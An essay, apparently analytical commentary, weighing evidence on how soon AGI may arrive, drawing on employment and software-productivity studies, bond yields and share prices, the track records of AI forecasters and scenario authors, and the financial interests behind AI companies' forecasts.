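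Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in the data for July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and it appears more in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them than in jobs where they use it as an aid.

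Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of job losses across the economy. Employment rose about 6% in their sample and about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates for the decline in young people's jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the employment gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Their own caveats are more serious than the interest-rate objection. Exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. They describe their results as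 early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

Other researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The British result makes a purely American explanation less likely, but higher interest rates and the aftermath of the pandemic affected both countries, so they remain possible causes. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), a review by the French Treasury, concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms still make modest use of it.

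A survey by the Banque de France, the French central bank, suggests why any effect on total employment is still hard to see. Genre and Parpais (2026) analysed answers from about 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees. Two-thirds used generative AI, mainly in support functions, but only 31% of these users, or about a fifth of all the firms, had already seen productivity gains. Firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment within three years.

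Even if AI caused the entire 19% gap, the gap would be weak evidence that AGI is near. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the codified knowledge people learn from books, while the practical knowledge they gain from experience still protects older workers. AI that replaces only codified knowledge could appear long before AGI, so the gap is almost as likely if AGI is far off as if it is near. A similar gap among experienced workers would be stronger evidence, because it would suggest that AI had begun to acquire practical knowledge too.

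### More code, but not much more software

AI should affect output in software first. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with other developers from the same period would have been misleading, because many of those developers were probably using AI privately.

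The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who adopted all three recorded 180% more commits, the small bundles of changes in which programmers save their work. The increase was much larger at the start of the production process than at the end.

| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with before |
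|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that a surplus of code is a poor replacement for people's time. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, the output of one stage is

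output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Unlimited code would then raise the output of that stage by only 26%, unless people also did more reviewing and testing. The equal weights are illustrative, but the gain would be limited whatever the weights were.

The gains are smaller still when measured by use. The researchers found that the number of new apps across the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge has risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where AI may be helping more.

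These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human bottlenecks limit much of the gain from AI. They are less informative about AI research, because experimental code inside an AI company only has to run and give a trustworthy answer, while an app needs reviewers, a release and customers. The limit on gains would also rise if AI learned to do the reviewing. A growing ratio of releases to commits would therefore be a better sign that AGI is near than another increase in commits.

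### The test from interest rates

Jobs and sales figures describe the present, but the price of a 30-year bond depends on what investors expect over the next 30 years. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using bond prices to find out whether investors expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, and even less if they expect to die soon. Either way, borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise.

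The simplest version is an equation that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, ρ is how much people prefer having something now to having it later, and σ is how willing people are to move spending from one period to another. A risk of extinction raises ρ.

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, which Chow and colleagues considered close to the level in rich countries in 2023. Growth of 30% a year, their definition of transformative AI that goes well, gives a rate of 31%. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2, and even at 2 the rate with 30% growth would be 16%.

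Chow and colleagues studied inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and found that higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Inflation forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. The bonds have existed for only a few decades, so there are few independent 20-year periods to compare, and none includes growth near 30%.

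Their original post, from early 2023, concluded from low real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. The question was still open in March 2026, when Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in real rates, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

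A rate of 31% is what we would see if everyone were certain that explosive growth had begun. Investors who only think it possible would demand much less. Suppose a lender wants 2% a year in normal times, and there is a probability p that, before the loan ends in T years, either humanity dies out or everyone becomes so rich that the repayment is worthless. To make up for that risk, the lender needs

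1 + r = 1.02 × (1 − p)^(−1/T)

| Chance of extinction or abundance before repayment | Real rate on a 10-year bond | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 4.4% |

In this model, a 10-year rate of around 2% would mean that investors as a whole do not expect a 50% chance of extinction or abundance within ten years. It would hardly rule out a 5% chance, because that would raise the rate by only half a percentage point, which is easy to miss when so much else moves interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about AI's effect on rates, and one governor argued that tariffs were pushing the natural rate strongly downwards. A low rate is also compatible with AGI that arrives soon but raises growth only modestly.

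### Why good news about AI might lower rates

The equation has known exceptions. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this objection. If AI keeps inventing new goods that people want, an extra dollar could remain valuable however rich people become, and they would keep saving. The same is true if people care only about being richer than their neighbours. Neither exception affects the equation's prediction for extinction.

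Uncertainty about future growth can also lower rates, because people save as a precaution. Inequality may matter more. In the model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. This can happen because, if the gains go to people who own shares, everyone else may expect to consume less even as the economy grows, and so put more money into safe bonds.

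Bond yields have moved in the opposite direction to the one Chow and colleagues predicted. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases for which forecasters on Metaculus brought their AGI dates forward rather than pushing them back.

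Under the standard model, this means that investors reacted to each release by expecting either less growth or a lower chance of extinction or abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points. If these effects added up, 30 releases would have lowered it by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe and a good reason to look for another explanation.

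Inequality is one possible explanation for the fall in yields. Another, which Howard Kung and James Paron helped develop in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that AI-driven growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, and neither explanation accounts for this difference. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that their data can't show what investors expect it to do. Their sample also ends before the 2026 models.

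This weakens the interest-rate test more when rates are low than when they rise. If AI news can lower rates, then low rates don't show that investors dismiss AGI. But if long-term real rates rose by several percentage points in many countries, with no obvious cause such as government debt, that would still be a striking sign that investors expect AGI. We couldn't tell from the rise alone whether they expected riches or extinction.

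Markets could also be wrong. A trader who expects extinction has little reason to correct the price by holding a bet until it pays off, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. The trader could still profit if other investors became worried before then, but would have to guess when that would happen.

### Share prices and data centres

Chow and colleagues consider share prices harder to interpret than interest rates as evidence that investors believe in AGI. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. The prospect of extinction lowers share prices. A high share price for one AI company may also mean only that investors expect it to beat its rivals.

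A very high valuation does not require AGI. A common rule of thumb is

value = next year's profit / (required return − profit growth)

If investors want a return of 10% a year and expect profits to grow by 4% a year forever, a company worth $1 trillion has to earn $60 billion a year. With a profit margin of 20%, it needs annual sales of $300 billion. It could reach that by selling software to 100 million office workers for $3,000 a year each. An AI assistant would have to be very useful to sell that widely at that price, but it could be far less capable than one that replaced those workers. Investors can pay $1 trillion before the company makes any profit, as long as they expect sales like these later, with enough extra to make up for the wait.

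People who think the company will probably fail could also pay the same price, because a 10% chance of being worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing average out to $1 trillion. We can't tell from the price alone which group is buying. A fall in the price also doesn't show that investors have stopped believing in AGI, since they may have decided that competitors or governments will take most of the profit.

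Spending on data centres is a somewhat better guide, because the people who approve it know more about unreleased models than most shareholders do. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Wachter and Wachter (2026) in which large technology firms' spending on AI, combined with industry forecasts, implies high expectations for GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. This is hard to reconcile with the fall in bond yields. Bond investors and the companies may disagree, or the companies may be spending to keep up with one another rather than because they share a forecast.

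The spending is also better evidence about the next few years than about AGI. Suppose chips wear out or become obsolete after five years, and a company wants a 10% return. For every $100 it spends on them, it needs to earn about $26 a year after running costs, starting almost at once. A company that buys such chips in 2026 is therefore expecting strong demand before about 2031, not preparing for AGI in 2035. That demand might come from AGI or from a great many customers for less capable AI. Long-lived investments, such as power stations built for AI alone, would be better evidence of what companies expect after 2031.

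## Checking forecasters against their record

Market prices show only indirectly what investors expect from AI. Forecasters state their dates and probabilities outright, and enough of those dates have passed that others can check the results.

A high hit rate means little by itself, because someone who predicts every evening that the sun will rise is always right. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains, we can only compare forecasters with one another on the same questions. The comparison can include a simple rule, such as assuming that the current trend continues.

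### How the Forecasting Research Institute questions its panel

The institute's standing panel began in June 2025 and answers new questions every month. In recruiting it, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) sought the people policymakers would be most likely to consult: heavily cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. Of the 4,013 people on their lists, 280 (about 7%) had completed at least one survey, compared with 3.5% of those from industry.

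The institute weights the answers so that the panel resembles the original lists, and this hardly changes the main results. But weighting corrects only for characteristics that the institute can observe. If people who consider AGI a silly subject are less likely to join, the weighted panel will still contain too few of them.

The superforecasters come from a separate list. Most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament that was funded by a US intelligence research agency and had questions mainly about geopolitics. They have shown unusual skill at forecasting, but not necessarily at forecasting AI. They also spend more time on the surveys, with a median of 90 minutes each compared with 44 for the experts.

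Panelists see background data and the exact rules for settling each question, and the institute ties part of their pay to accuracy. It uses the Brier score for probabilities. For quantities, panelists give a median and the values they think have a 25% and a 75% chance of being too high. If f is the forecast for quantile q and x is what happens, the penalty is

q × (x − f) if the forecast was too low, and (1 − q) × (f − x) if it was too high

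The median expert predicted that generative AI will assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, and gave a 25% chance that the share will be below 9%. For the 9% figure, the quantile q is 0.25, so each percentage point by which the forecast is too high adds three times as much to the penalty as each point by which it is too low. Like the Brier score, this scoring rule rewards forecasters for stating what they believe.

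Some questions can't be settled by outside data, so the panel's own judgment has to settle them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of its panelists will say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress has been "rapid", meaning that AI can match or surpass the best people in most fields. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different claims, because someone who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the mistake after readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed it out.

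The AGI question in the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 results avoids this problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree. Assuming AGI comes this century, its medians are 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' middle range is 2039 to 2065.

The same survey repeated a question from 2025 about how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small for nine months in which AI improved so much. The panel's record suggests that it hadn't expected most of that progress, so foresight probably doesn't explain why its answers changed so little.

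### How earlier panels did

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 (1 is the worst possible). Across this question and three language and maths benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

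These forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat that rule.

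A later group did much better on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines that beat people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were close, except for one large miss on a cybersecurity test. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only about $19 billion, while actual revenue was $30.4 billion.

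| Forecasters | Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey for 2025 | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey for 2025 | Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Survey for 2025 | Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Survey for 2025 | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
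| Expert panel, 2025 | FrontierMath score on Tiers 1–3 by the end of 2030 | 75% | 97.6% on the harder Tier 4 by September 2026 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

The last two rows suggest that the standing panel has the same weakness as the tournament. It expected FrontierMath to last into the 2030s, and AI finished the hardest part in about a year. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a time horizon close to the panel's year-end forecast. If the horizon kept doubling every four months after that, it would be about 12 hours by the end of December.

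The panel also considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by the end of 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and that it had checked their work in Lean, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

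This forecast looks badly wrong, but the question could still resolve as "No". A "Yes" requires a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, and most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that AI's part was original and probably indispensable. The prize rules also require a wait of at least two years after publication. Several forecasters gave low probabilities for 2027 because of that wait, so their 10% was partly a forecast about the institute's procedures. Others doubted that language models could do creative mathematics at all, and they have turned out to be wrong whatever the institute decides.

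The panels have repeatedly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did on problems with checkable answers, so it is reasonable to move their forecasts about maths and coding earlier. This record is a weaker reason to move their AGI forecast of 2050 earlier, because AGI as they define it also requires AI to do nearly all the messy work in every office job, and nobody has yet scored the panels on that.

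### What Anthropic's staff expect

People who work at AI companies might be better informed about AI progress. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compare the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. They surveyed 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of the public in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Among the staff, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

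The two groups have similar views of what AI can do now, and they see a similar link between automation of their own job and higher unemployment. They therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve, and the gap is large. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median implied growth in US GDP in 2030 was 5.4% for Americans and 17.1% for employees.

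The 91% is a share of people, not a probability. If every employee thought the chance was 60%, all of them could truthfully say they expected it. Neither group has a published record on questions like this one. The staff see unreleased models and use AI more, which should help them forecast, but people who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to apply to Anthropic. The survey measures the gap between the groups well but gives little help in deciding which is right.

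### Grading *AI 2027*

Forecasters who write a scenario commit to a whole sequence of events, rather than answering separate questions as they would in a survey. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might progress from unreliable agents in 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. It contains many checkable figures.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored each of AI 2027's numerical predictions by pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 0.65. They judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on schedule, including that of agents that impress in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks.

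The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in its published graph. The two ratios differ because the graph contained an error.

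The overall grade also depends on how the parts are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, or 84% using the median. They explain why they prefer the lower figure and published their spreadsheet, so they don't seem to have chosen it to flatter themselves. But since the grade depends on the method, a difference of ten points doesn't mean much.

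To turn a pace into a date, divide the time the scenario allowed by the pace:

months after April 2025 = months in the scenario / pace

The scenario was published 32 months before the end of 2027, its date for superintelligence. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 32 months become 49, which moves the date to about May 2029. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%, which gives a date between spring 2028 and early 2029. These calculations assume a constant pace. In February 2026 the graders expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay superintelligence to about mid-2030, a year later than the calculation at 65%.

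*AI 2027* was therefore too fast on most of what people could measure. But to know whether a forecast of slow progress was closer, we would have to grade it on the same list, and the 2022 tournament suggests that many experts would have done worse. The grades can change quickly. In February, AI's contribution to research was one of the scenario's slowest measures. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that it was five months ahead of schedule.

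### Revising a forecast

The same group has changed its AGI dates several times. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, during 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic moved their dates later. In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland began to move theirs earlier again.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 | |
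| First quarter of 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; an easier requirement |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | The same | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the first move. Some came from data. METR had tested new models, and the forecasters cut their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Another was a judgment by Kokotajlo, who lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 = 1.6 doublings), roughly a third of the total move. The lower requirement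 may well be correct, but it means the date moved partly because the threshold changed, not only because of new evidence about the pace of progress.

The November revision counts more against the model. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

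Results with a 4% probability do happen. They should still reduce confidence in the model. Suppose someone had been 90% sure that the model was sound, and thought that if it wasn't, a result like this had a 30% chance. Then

odds that the model is sound = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.04 / 0.30) = 1.2

which is a probability of about 55%. The other possibility is that METR's figure is too high. METR itself would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 instead of 2, and in that case both the surprise and the reason for revising would mostly disappear.

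Besides the old model, the forecasters used several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They also tried using only the old model's simulated futures that matched METR's result, which gave a median of February 2027. That method deserves the least weight because it relies on the model's predictions in futures that had very low probability under the model. When the forecasters also required these futures to show a modest speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

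A forecaster who never changed a date during 2026 would have been ignoring evidence, so frequent revisions aren't a bad sign in themselves. But good revisions have two properties that we can test. The first is that nobody can predict their direction, since a forecaster who knows that the next revision will be to an earlier date should make it now. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* finds that almost everyone it tracks moved their dates later in 2025, and that everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier twice more. If each direction is equally likely, three moves in the same direction happen by chance a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the first moves were too small.

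The second property concerns the size of the changes. If a forecaster starts at probability p and uses evidence well, then on average

sum of squared changes = p × (1 − p)

where the last change is the jump to 0 or 1 when the answer arrives. Someone who starts at 50% has an expected total of 0.25. Suppose they go down to 30%, back to 50% and then up to 80%. Those moves add up to 0.17, and the expected square of the final jump is another 0.16, which makes 0.33. Too large a total over many questions would show that a forecaster overreacts to news, and too small a total would show stubbornness. One question proves neither.

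The AI Futures Project's forecasts can be checked against its record because the group updates them often and publishes probabilities, dates and reasons each time. The revisions so far suggest that the forecasters respond to evidence but that their model is not yet reliable. Their November dates could therefore shift by another year or more, in either direction.

### Individuals who were wrong, in both directions

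Ajeya Cotra has one of the better short-range records, having come third of the 421 people in the survey for 2025. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The old trend implied just under 20 hours, and she added a little in case progress had sped up.

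Cotra withdrew the forecast seven weeks later. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, and it could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

GPT-6 Astra's horizon in the autumn was about 40 hours, or a working week, the top of her original range. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will be roughly 80 hours at the end of December. Her January median was much too low, and her March guess is probably somewhat high, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks. Even one of the best forecasters could not predict a single well-measured quantity a year ahead to within a factor of two.

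Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the best-known error in the other direction. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years have now passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones.

Hinton's forecast drew a conclusion about jobs from a claim about capability. AI did become good at finding particular abnormalities in scans. But radiologists also decide which scans to order, compare results with a patient's history and talk to other doctors, and hospitals must deal with regulators and liability. Anyone who predicts the end of a profession from a benchmark score is making the same inference. Hinton's mistake is less relevant to forecasts about AI research, where the people who build the AI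 also decide whether to use it.

Sceptics' record has been worse since 2025. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the Millennium problems. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution 15 months later. The Riemann proof, two months after that, also undercut the argument, common in 2025, that language models could not discover anything new.

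Professional forecasters also misjudged AI's progress at forecasting. In 2025 the election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to need 10–15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to need one or two years, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdraws his claim from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In the latest contest between ten professionals and the ten best AI forecasters, the professionals' lead was so small that it could easily be luck (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), which makes Cowen's estimate much closer than Silver's.

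These sceptics were wrong about particular abilities. Someone who said in 2025 that AGI would not arrive before 2033 has not been proved wrong, but if their reason was that AI could never do original mathematics, they now need a different reason for the forecast.

### Who gets counted as a good forecaster

All these records come from people who agreed to be checked. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, notes that most famous people in AI never make specific predictions, and that those who do rarely update them. Cotra's error is on record because she published three numbers and then wrote an essay about getting them wrong. A commentator who says every year that AI is "moving faster than people think" deserves less trust, because that claim is too vague to be shown wrong in the same way.

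Forecasters also attract attention after they have been right. If 1,000 people each guess five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 of them will get all five right, and journalists will interview some of the 31. To judge whether such a record shows skill, we need to know how many people made forecasts at the start, and whether the successful ones keep doing well on questions chosen in advance. Superforecasters as a group have kept doing well on such questions about geopolitics over several years.

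The questions are also a selected sample, because the ones that resolve early mostly concern benchmarks and other things that somebody already measures. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters did well on those and worse on revenue and public opinion. For instance, they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### Why a good year says little about 2040

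The people who were most accurate about 2025 disagree about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had close to zero correlation with their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to beat humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, could agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI by decades, because Erdil thinks the scores are weaker evidence of how close AI is to replacing people than Lifland does. When both predict the same result, its likelihood ratio is 1, so no number of such results will settle their argument. A record of short-range forecasts helps only where the two sides expected different results, such as on whether time horizons on real office work would catch up with those on METR's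 tasks.

Distant forecasts also depend on events that hardly affect short-range ones. Forecasters looking one year ahead can assume that companies will keep buying chips and that no law will stop them. For 2040, they have to allow for recessions, wars, regulation and methods that nobody has invented, and skill at extending a trend does not help them predict when it will end.

AI forecasters might eventually do this better than people. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they already equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody knows how much of this skill carries over to unusual ones, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Their track record on distant dates is also no longer than anyone else's.

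The next large set of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. Answers in 2030 would come too late to help anyone decide whether to believe a forecast for 2027.

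## Allowing for financial interest in a forecast

When people can't judge a forecast by the forecaster's record, they often ask what the forecaster stands to gain from it. Many of the best-known AGI forecasts come from people who run AI companies, own shares in them or sell them chips. These people also know more than most about unreleased models, so ignoring their forecasts would lose information. How much to discount those forecasts depends on how likely these people would have been to make the same ones if AGI were far off.

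### How money can move a date

A forecast can affect a forecaster's finances most directly through a company's share price. Suppose investors expect AGI to bring the company a large profit, and discount future profits by 15% a year. If they come to expect the profit in three years instead of eight, it is worth about twice as much to them today (1.15⁵ = 2.01). A believable forecast of an earlier date therefore benefits anyone about to sell shares in the company.

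A higher valuation also lets existing owners keep more of the company when it raises money. Anthropic raised $65 billion on May 28, 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *Anthropic Submits Secret S-1, Eyes October IPO At Near-Trillion Valuation* (2026), so the new investors received about 6.7% of the company. If excitement about AGI had raised its pre-investment value by 10%, from $900 billion to $990 billion, the same money would have bought about 6.2%. The difference is worth roughly $6 billion to the existing owners.

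Employees often own shares too. Someone with $2 million in shares loses $400,000 if the price falls by 20%, so they have a personal reason to hope investors stay excited. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the American public, lists existing shareholders as sellers alongside the company.

Recruitment can bias forecasts more subtly. A researcher may prefer an employer that seems about to build AGI, and a researcher who fears AGI may join a company that promises to build it carefully. In both cases the company ends up with staff who already believe AGI is near, so their forecasts can be sincere and still reflect how the company hires.

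### The contract that turned on AGI

Until April 2026 OpenAI also had a contractual reason to care about the word "AGI". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows what happened next:

1. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a commercial dispute.
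2. In December 2024 The Information reported a more concrete definition from the companies' 2023 agreement. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
3. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
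4. On April 27, 2026, the companies dropped the arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032.

The Decoder also reports that the AGI clause is gone. While it lasted, it gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. The profit definition was a poor measure of ability, because a company could earn $100 billion from AI far less capable than people and might earn nothing from a superintelligence it never released.

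On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*. A year earlier, a formal declaration could have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, so Microsoft would have had strong reason to demand proof. By September 2026, the statement had no effect under the companies' contract. Brockman was launching a product and risked little by making the claim, so it deserves little weight as evidence.

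### Forecasts beside funding rounds

Leaders of AI companies have made several of their most quoted statements close to a financing event. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote about superintelligence in the essay *The Intelligence Age*, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote about "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later he and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote a post about slowing AI down.

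| Date | Statement | Financing event |
|---|---|---|
| September 23, 2024 | Altman: superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" | OpenAI announced $6.6 billion of new funding nine days later |
| October 11, 2024 | Amodei: powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic six weeks later |
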